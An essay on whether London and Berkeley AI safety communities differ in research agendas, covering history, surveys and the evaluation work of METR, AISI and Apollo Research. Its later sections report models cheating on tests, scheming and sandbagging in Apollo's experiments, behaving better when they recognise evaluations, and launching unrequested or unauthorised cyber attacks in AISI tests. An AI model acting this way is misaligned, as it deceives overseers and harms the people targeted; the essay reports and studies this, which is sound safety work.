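# Do the research agendas of the London and Berkeley AI safety communities differ?

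## Which communities and which kinds of research are being compared?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Two of its main centres are London and Berkeley, California. People in the field sometimes say that London leans towards testing models, explaining their inner workings and working on policy, while Berkeley leans towards the mathematics and philosophy of AI safety. No published study appears to have settled whether this is true. To test it, researchers would have to define each kind of research and decide who counts as a member of each community, and there is no obvious way to do either.

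### The kinds of research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). In a typical capability evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, trail the best closed models in cyber skills. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A propensity evaluation might test whether a model cheats on a coding task when it has the chance.

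Governance research concerns the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that should apply to AI. The introductory essay *AI Risk Intro 2* describes it as the search for policies that minimise the risk from advanced systems. For example, researchers ask what an international agreement would have to contain to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) too soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such an agreement in 2025. MIRI is in Berkeley, so this example doesn't quite fit the stereotype.

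Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Researchers have long divided work on it by method. adamShimi (2021) divides it into conceptual and applied research in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls the two parts "empirical" and "conceptual" and distinguishes them by how people could check their results.

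He describes empirical alignment research as working much like biology or physics. Researchers train and test existing models, compare the results with their predictions, and use the comparison to design the next experiment. For example, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied whether a weak supervisor can draw out the full abilities of a stronger model, or whether the stronger model merely learns to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

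Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof. For example, Hubinger and colleagues used largely reasoning in 2019 to analyse whether training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. Carlsmith compares such work to philosophy and futurism, where people can think and argue but cannot look up the answer afterwards, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in those fields fairly poor.

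Agent foundations is the part of conceptual alignment that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agency, goals and trustworthy reasoning are. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) studied how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet had time to prove or refute. This paper fits Carlsmith's criterion somewhat awkwardly, because he treats mathematics as something people can check reliably, yet he lists this heavily mathematical paper as conceptual. This is probably because readers can check the proofs but cannot check in the same way whether the definitions capture what matters for alignment. It is simplest to let "conceptual" include proof as well as argument.

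Finally, AI control is research on limiting the harm a model could do even if it is not aligned. A researcher might ask how often a monitoring model would catch another model secretly inserting a flaw into software.

The remaining category, interpretability, overlaps with empirical alignment research. Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model can write out a chain of reasoning that is not how it reached its answer, and Lindsay and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal circuits involved when this happens. In one case, the model worked backwards to decide which false answer to give. The team then intervened on the features they had identified to confirm that those features caused the behaviour. The study is interpretability by any ordinary usage, but it is also empirical alignment research, and Carlsmith lists it as an example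 of that.

This matters for the comparison because people associate interpretability with London and alignment with Berkeley. If each project can have only one label, whoever sorts the projects decides whether a study like this one counts as interpretability or alignment. The label "alignment" is especially unhelpful on its own because it covers both the conceptual work Berkeley is known for and many experiments.

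Labels also change over time. Carlsmith points out that some topics began as theory and later became open to experiment. Two examples are deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues some other aim, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people could not check unaided. A researcher who has worked on either for ten years may have been classed as conceptual at first and empirical later, without changing subject.

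### Berkeley

The Berkeley community is older than the London one, and MIRI is its oldest institution. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a serious problem, and MIRI says it shifted most of its research to that problem.

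Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The forum LessWrong grew out of these posts, and the rationalist community formed around the forum. The community is a social and intellectual circle whose members try to reason and make decisions better. Many of them came to see advanced AI as the most important problem they could work on.

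In 2013 the institute took its present name and moved into an office shared with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), another rationalist organisation. MIRI (2013) listed contact between the two organisations' communities among the benefits. It also noted that MIRI was now conveniently close to the University of California, Berkeley, which it described as fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic. This was useful because MIRI was then working on foundational mathematics.

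The university has its own centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of a standard AI textbook, led the group of academics who founded it in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the foundation recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch. The Berkeley community therefore has academic origins as well as the rationalist ones that MIRI represents.

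Shared offices connect much of the Berkeley community. In their summer 2022 guide for newcomers, community members ES and Vaidehi described two main offices near the university campus. The team behind LessWrong ran Lightcone, where about 40 people worked in a given week and about 140 had access. The non-profit Redwood Research ran Constellation, which housed staff from several organisations, including MIRI. A commenter who updated the guide in 2025 believed that Lightcone had closed, and added FAR Labs to the list of Berkeley offices open to visitors and members.

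Constellation is now an independent non-profit institute with a research centre in Berkeley. According to *Constellation Institute*, an entry on the job board The Impact Job, over 200 people use the workspace each week. The figure seems to come from Constellation's own description and includes people who aren't researchers, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

### London

London's AI safety community began with DeepMind, which started in the city in 2010 and later became part of Google. For years, people who wanted to do technical safety research in London had few other places to work. DeepMind still has its London offices at King's Cross. According to TechRound, Google and Meta are also there in 2026, and OpenAI has a long-term base nearby.

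That changed in the autumn of 2023. In September a group of researchers and organisers opened the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for small organisations and independent researchers. On 2 November the British government launched the AI Safety Institute at its international summit at Bletchley Park, and in February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 ministers dissolved the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute, which stayed in London, into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's website still named the old department in October, but by then the Cabinet Office was publishing the institute's appointments, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

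LISA's founders modelled it partly on institutions in Berkeley. When Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced the centre, they named Constellation and FAR Labs as examples of the kind of institution the field needed, and complained that London had seen little such investment. LISA's early tenants included Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, as well as training programmes such as ARENA, LASR Labs and the London extension of MATS, a research fellowship that also has an office in Berkeley.

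LISA has moved twice as it has grown. In its invitation *BlueDot Leaving Party*, BlueDot Impact recalled starting with LISA in Moorgate, then moving to Whitechapel and later Shoreditch. The party marked the departure of most of BlueDot's staff for San Francisco, but LISA stayed. Open Charities' entry *Safe Ai London Ltd* lists the Shoreditch address, 25 Holywell Row, as of June 2026.

MIRI and CFAR were sharing an office in Berkeley ten years before LISA opened in London. A comparison of everything each city has ever produced will therefore favour Berkeley in the kinds of work that were common before 2023. Much of the early work on alignment was conceptual because there were no capable models to experiment on. Current staff and recent output are a fairer test of whether the two communities differ today.

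### Where each community ends

Berkeley is only one part of the Bay Area, which also includes Oakland, San Francisco and Silicon Valley, though people abroad often use the two names interchangeably. A former San Francisco resident wrote the post *PSA* to correct this mistake, explaining that the rationalist community is in Berkeley and Oakland and that the 45-minute train ride from San Francisco is long enough to keep people from going to events. ES and Vaidehi also described the San Francisco community as overlapping with Berkeley's but distinct from it, with fewer rationalists and fewer people focused on AI. These are residents' impressions rather than measurements, but they agree.

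Most of the large laboratories are across the bay from Berkeley. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in San Francisco, while Google and Meta have their headquarters in Silicon Valley, so one person who replied to *PSA* exaggerated in claiming that all the big AI companies were in San Francisco. None of the four is a Berkeley institution. Whether to count their safety teams as part of "Berkeley" is probably the most consequential choice in the comparison, because it can change the totals for every kind of research that needs large models.

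Commuting makes the line harder to draw. According to the same post, many people accept a miserable commute to live near their friends in the East Bay. A safety researcher who lives in Berkeley, eats dinner with rationalists and works at a laboratory in San Francisco belongs to the Berkeley community socially, but her research agenda is her employer's. The workplace therefore seems the better guide for comparing research agendas.

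England has a similar problem. Oxford and Cambridge, each about an hour from London by train, have their own AI safety researchers with close ties to London. Fox and colleagues reported that researchers affiliated with both universities were working remotely from LISA, and they hoped to strengthen links with Trajan House, a comparable office in Oxford. LISA's *Dine & Align* brought 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes to London to have dinner and discuss their projects. They came as guests, which suggests that Cambridge has its own community rather than a branch of London's. An Oxford researcher with a permanent desk in Shoreditch is harder to place, because a count by affiliation would put them in Oxford and a count by desk in London.

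An organisation's staff also may not all work in its home city. LISA's founders argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. A paper from Anthropic may therefore have authors in San Francisco, London or both, and readers cannot tell which from the company's name alone.

### Narrow and broad senses of "AI safety"

In the narrow sense, AI safety concerns human extinction or disasters on a comparable scale. In the broad sense, it also includes lesser harms, down to self-driving car crashes. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, who was a founding research director at AISI, argues that this ambiguity was deliberate. In his view, people who worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 partly because its breadth made their concern look more respectable. Some of them later promoted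 the term "AI existential safety" to return to the narrow sense.

Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at AISI, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Leaders of London's most prominent new institution therefore used both senses of the term from the start. "Alignment" has also changed meaning. In 2021 Krueger considered it the term more specific to existential risk, but a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". How people describe their own field is therefore weak evidence of what they work on.

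The organisations define their scope differently. MIRI describes its purpose as helping to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Constellation lists its concerns as permanent loss of human control, extreme mass casualties and the entrenchment of large authoritarian regimes. When the British government renamed AISI, it gave a more mixed list, including chemical and biological weapons as well as fraud and child sexual abuse. LISA's charitable objects, as Open Charities reproduces them, refer only to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI.

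A narrow definition of AI safety would probably exclude more people from the London side than from the Berkeley side. For example, AISI staff have run large experiments on how well conversational AI changes people's political views. This work clearly counts as AI safety research under a broad definition, but under a narrow one it counts only if mass persuasion is a plausible route to catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

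## Who says that London and Berkeley differ, and what exactly do they claim?

The written record on how London and Berkeley differ is a handful of posts, mostly by people describing a visit, a conference or a job. The posts make several different claims, few of them about research agendas. No published source appears to state the stereotype in full.

### Statements about priorities

The most direct claim of a difference comes from *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post arguing for shared AI safety offices in more cities. Its author says the UK and Bay Area movements have "distinct identities and priorities" and thinks the resulting debate improves the work on both sides.

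This is weak evidence, because the post doesn't support the claim or name any priority that differs. "Priorities" could mean research agendas, but it could also mean which laws to lobby for or how closely to work with AI companies. The UK and the Bay Area are also much larger than the two cities, so the statement could be true even if London and Berkeley were much alike. The author was warning that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and used the two movements as an example of the benefits of separation.

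ES and Vaidehi were more specific in their 2022 guide, calling Berkeley "particularly focused on technical AI alignment". They wrote for newcomers to effective altruism, a movement whose members, including many AI safety researchers, try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They compare Berkeley with other effective altruism communities, especially San Francisco's, where some organisations work on global poverty or alternatives to meat. Compared with those causes, interpretability and evaluations would both count as technical safety work. Their examples also include Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models, so even in 2022 "technical alignment" in Berkeley included experimental as well as conceptual work.

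At least one Berkeley organisation fits the city's stereotype: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, recalls ARC's reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract", in contrast to approaches that seemed more concrete, such as interpretability. But ARC earned this reputation by comparison with AI safety organisations in general, many of them also in Berkeley, so it is weak evidence about the city as a whole.

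People who promote London don't seem to claim that it has a speciality. When Fox and colleagues announced LISA, they didn't tie its mission to any particular agenda. In a testimonial for LISA, Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, said London needed such a space because it had a relatively large number of safety researchers, strong universities and offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone could make almost the same case for the Bay Area.

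### Researchers who know both places

Marius Hobbhahn, later of Apollo Research in London, spent about ten days in Berkeley and San Francisco in the summer of 2022. He loved the density of committed safety researchers there and the quality of the discussions (Hobbhahn, 2022). He was surprised that his "up to date" knowledge from online sources was three to six months behind the research. The lag arose because results take time to write up and publish. He concluded that people elsewhere who are interested in alignment should visit from time to time.

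Hobbhahn's claim is about access to information, and he doesn't mention any difference in agenda. However, a lag in information could look like one. If researchers in London took up a topic six months after researchers in Berkeley, a count of projects on any given day might suggest that the two groups had different agendas, even if London was following the same agenda later. Hobbhahn said he might change his mind on many things after a longer stay, and he was writing before LISA and AISI opened.

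Geoffrey Irving has much longer experience. He left DeepMind for AISI, where he was a research director and then chief scientist, and announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would move back to the Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research. He thinks safety teams inside AI companies choose from too narrow a range of strategies. He argues that they concentrate on work that needs privileged access to the newest models, and that cultural preferences and some groupthink narrow the range further.

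Irving includes his former self in this criticism. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, and he now calls this a "bad take". Both employers are in London, so he changed his view of which research was worth doing without moving to another city. He doesn't compare London's research agendas with the Bay Area's, although he is unusually well placed to do so.

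None of these writers denies that the cities differ. This may be only weak evidence that they do, because people have little reason to write a post saying that two places are similar.

### Differences in culture and belief

Describing Berkeley's culture, ES and Vaidehi wrote that most effective altruists there took existential risk very seriously, expected human-level AI soon, or both. They warned newcomers of a "doom-y" mood that sometimes extended to social events.

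*Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London (2024)* describes nearly the opposite mood at an effective altruism conference in London. The attendee who wrote it sensed a consensus among the people they met that "Bay-Area EA" did not deserve much trust or deference. Many of these people thought AI safety was important but not overwhelmingly so, and hardly anyone seemed to hold extreme "doomer" beliefs. The attendee admitted that selection effects had strongly influenced who they talked to, and that they held fairly strong opinions on the subject themselves.

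The replies to the post give further reasons for caution. About 55% of attendees came from outside the UK, including 196 from the United States, according to the conference app, so the attendees were not a sample of Londoners. One commenter said that, of the movement's main conferences, the London event was the least focused on the long-term future. The event also clashed with LessOnline, a Bay Area conference run by the team behind LessWrong. A LessOnline organiser guessed that 30 to 40 people would have wanted to attend both, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The clash probably kept away some of the people most likely to hold the views that the attendee didn't encounter.

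The same organiser said he wished the effective altruism community would disband, though he was very unsure whether it did more harm than good. So the distrust is mutual, and some of it seems to be between effective altruists and rationalists rather than between London and the Bay Area. It is also unclear how many researchers feel either way. Irpan (2024), explaining his switch to AI safety, complained that people often conflate the research field with the community. He likes "wading into" the community but doesn't go to many Bay Area rationalist or effective altruist gatherings.

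Surveys of effective altruists show no stable gap between Britain and the United States. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Dullaghan reported that 13.99% of British respondents and 20.32% of Americans chose AI risk as their top cause. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that British respondents gave AI risk relatively higher priority than Americans did. They also combined the ratings into a score for how far people favoured long-term causes over global health and similar ones. The British average was about 0.18 higher, with a standard deviation of around 1 in each country, and they considered this difference small in substance. The 2018 percentages count people's top choices while the 2024 results use ratings, so attitudes may not have reversed as much as the comparison suggests.

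National figures are also a poor guide to the two cities, especially in the American case. In 2024, 6.7% of all respondents lived in London and 13.5% in the UK as a whole, so about half of the British respondents were Londoners. The Bay Area had 5.7% and the United States 34.4%, so only about one in six American respondents lived there. Most effective altruists aren't AI safety researchers in any case.

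The surveys of researchers record their employers, not their cities. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He published the results in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. The median answer to one question was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

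The five respondents from MIRI gave probabilities between 66% and 98%, and the ten from the Future of Humanity Institute, which was in Oxford, gave between 10% and 56%. The two from CHAI or UC Berkeley gave 15% and 63%, so the answers do not divide neatly between Berkeley and England. The respondent who gave 15% answered both questions exactly as someone at the Oxford institute did. The sample contains no identifiable Londoners, because DeepMind was the only London organisation Bensinger approached and no respondent named it as their employer. Bensinger also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

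Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had run a larger survey in August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which 75 of 135 researchers answered. The respondents' median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The survey asked a different question from Bensinger's and had a different mix of employers. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. A few more replies from one pessimistic organisation can noticeably raise a sample's average estimate, and the same would be true of an average for Berkeley.

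More recently, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers about when they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. But no published survey appears to break down answers to either question by city. The view that Berkeley's researchers expect human-level AI sooner than London's and are more pessimistic about it is therefore based on anecdotes and the views of a few people at MIRI.

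### Four different claims

Someone who says that London leans towards interpretability might mean only that more interpretability researchers work in London than in Berkeley. A complete headcount could test this if people agreed on who belongs to each community. But it would be weak evidence of the communities' priorities, because a larger community tends to have more people in almost every field.

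They might instead mean that interpretability takes up a larger share of London's research effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of London's 300 safety researchers and 45 of Berkeley's 150 work on interpretability. London would have more interpretability researchers, but Berkeley would lean more towards interpretability, with 30% of its researchers in the field compared with London's 20%.

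The stereotype depends on this version of the claim, because "leans towards" is naturally a statement about shares. Testing it requires a count of all the safety researchers in each city as well as those in the field in question. A specialisation ratio then compares each city's share with the share in both cities combined. Similar shares would count against the claim, as would a gap that disappeared after relabelling a few borderline projects or moving the boundary of the Bay Area. Headcounts are also a crude measure of effort. By the end of Irving's time at AISI, about 20% of his technical advising was on alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's other research, so no single label would describe his work well.

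A separate claim is that researchers in the two cities hold different beliefs. To support it, a survey would have to ask researchers in both cities the same questions and record their employers as well as where they lived. If Berkeley's answers were still more pessimistic with MIRI's researchers excluded, the claim would look fairly strong, but if the gap disappeared, MIRI would account for the difference.

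Even if the two communities hold different beliefs, that wouldn't establish that their research agendas differ. Two people who expect human-level AI within five years may respond differently, one by working on AI control and the other by drafting legislation. Colleagues can also run the same evaluation while disagreeing about whether AI could cause human extinction.

The boldest claim is that the place itself causes the difference, for example because people adopt the interests of those they have lunch with. A gap in shares would not be enough to show this, since it might only reflect which employers are in each city. Researchers who moved between the cities, kept the same employer and then changed agenda would be better evidence. Another test would compare organisations of the same kind across the two cities, such as company laboratories or university centres. If the gap disappeared, the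 mix of employers would be the likelier explanation, though the result would be rough because there are few organisations of each kind. Individual careers are also hard to interpret. Irving, for example, planned to change his city, his employer and the focus of his work in a single move.

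## Are evaluations a London speciality?

METR, a non-profit and Berkeley's main evaluator, produces the graph that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls the most famous chart in artificial intelligence. The graph shows how the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown over time. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an organisation known for unusually theoretical work. London's main evaluators are AISI and Apollo Research. Both cities do evaluations, but their evaluators may test different properties of models.

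### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart plots the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon is not the length of time a model can work unattended.

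METR starts the calculation by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable measured times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

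Next, METR gives the model the same tasks and a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear success criteria, so software can score them automatically. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the model may have cheated, and several people review these before METR settles the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

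Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. It uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve depends on the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. One way to write it is:

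*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The values of *β* and *h* are those that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives *p* = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *β* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

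A model can consistently succeed or fail at individual tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version of the measurement. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where METR's measurement reached its limit

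Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled about every seven months. But the trend depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones. Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models tended to fall and those of newer ones to rise, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

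The estimates for the best models were also very uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It affected earlier models less, because results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models pass more of the tasks.

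In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and it had few left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

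Cheating caused a separate problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. Counting them all as failures could underestimate the model's ability, since it may also be able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them all as successes would reward the cheating.

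METR also warns against treating the horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. Most real work also has success criteria that software can't score. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the resulting gap between METR's horizons and performance on real work, using data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own work. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. These figures are second-hand and include Naam's own adjustments, but METR's caveats also suggest that its horizons overstate what AI can do in real work.

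### METR's turn to AI research and whole companies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, says the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the update only partly solves the problem of measuring such long tasks.

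The update also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

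METR has become more interested in whether AI is speeding up AI research. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Over ten working days, METR gave the model five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. The published summary does not assess the model's alignment.

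METR followed this with a study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development at the company was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can't check the figure properly because, as METR acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

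METR (2025) proposed in its November 2025 progress report to regularly assess the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI, first for each company as a whole and then for the industry. Capability tests would be one input, along with evidence from real-world effects and answers from the companies. METR's main concern is therefore autonomy, meaning what AI systems could do without human direction, particularly in AI research.

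### What AISI tests

AISI grew out of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI by evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research and sharing information. AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release models.

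In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said the institute would move discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical". This is close to an official statement of the London half of the stereotype. A year later Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, made the same argument in *Our First Year*, writing that if people feared AI might help with cyber attacks or resist human control, "let's measure that risk". But METR had been developing its own evaluation software in Berkeley since 2023, so enthusiasm for measurement wasn't limited to London.

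AISI's remit was wide from the start. The 2023 paper listed four priorities: capabilities that could help criminals or other attackers, effects on society, the strength of companies' safeguards, and loss of control. AISI's current website lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas. Under autonomy, AISI tests whether models can carry out AI research or copy themselves, which overlaps with METR's work.

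Ilott and Leung describe three ways of testing. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick picture of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in much greater depth. Human uplift studies resemble randomised trials. Some participants, such as novices or computer science students, use AI on a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure how much better people do with the model than without it, which a time horizon can't measure. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year.

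To test models on cyber attacks, AISI also builds simulated computer networks and has a model attempt a long attack on them. It can score these tests by counting complete attacks or the steps a model reaches. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably the model can do this. On a standard calculation, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Soon afterwards AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step simulations.

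The score also depends on how much computing power the model may use during the test. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve, and how quickly the most advanced models seemed to be improving. An evaluator that allows little computing power may therefore underestimate a model, and two evaluators that set different limits may get different results for the same model.

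AISI tests propensities as well as capabilities. In late 2025 it published alignment evaluations of three Claude models, and in April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It then found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating had also made METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret.

In September 2026 it tested whether GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, would attack targets outside its instructions. The test ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers cyber skills, but its main finding is about how the model used them.

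In a similar failure, which AISI disclosed in 2026, AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI described changes to the security of its testing environment and later, in October, published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack in that incident. Measuring dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous when models are given realistic tools, so secure testing has become part of AISI's research.

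Four of AISI's 2026 posts report a test of a new model named in the title, and all four concern cyber attacks. But Ilott and Leung say the institute can't publish every result, because many contain sensitive material. AISI probably withholds more of its work on chemical and biological weapons than of its work on, say, persuasion. Its publications therefore show that cyber security is a major interest, but not how it divides its effort.

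### How Apollo tests for scheming

Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers or users don't share. Its best-known tests concern what a model will do when it has a reason to deceive people, so they cover a narrower range of topics than AISI's.

In a typical test, researchers give the model a goal, some tools and a set of documents that contain a reason to deceive. The model might read that its operators intend to replace it, or that they will restrict it if it scores too highly on an exam. The researchers then look for covert actions, such as lying about what it has done or deliberately underperforming. They often read the model's written reasoning too, because a wrong answer on the exam could be an honest mistake. The main result is the share of runs in which the model acted covertly.

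Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo used such tests in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Five of the six models schemed in at least one setting. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent and kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. In many of the tests the researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so the study mainly showed that models could scheme, not that they often would in ordinary use.

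In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an attempt to train the behaviour away. They taught two OpenAI models to recall and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The results were less reassuring than they looked, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. In one training run, the rate at which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that the awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well when they suspected they were being watched, as a scheming model would.

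This problem persists in newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. METR can at least partly address the limits of its capability tests by using longer tasks. Apollo would need scenarios that a capable model can't distinguish from real use, and these become harder to write as models improve. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, so the percentages include only the awareness that researchers can detect.

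### Do the two cities test different properties?

METR in Berkeley and AISI in London both tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, so their work can be compared fairly directly. METR measured how long a task the model could complete, mainly in software, while AISI measured how far it could get through a simulated attack. Both tested capabilities, but METR's result is mainly relevant to what AI could do without people, and AISI's is mainly relevant to what AI could help attackers do.

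Misuse is the clearest difference between the main evaluators. AISI studies cyber attacks, biological tools, fraud and persuasion, and METR has no comparable programme. One reason, according to the 2023 policy paper, is that only governments can run evaluations that depend on secret national security knowledge. That has little to do with London's research culture, and a government institute in Berkeley might well have chosen similar topics.

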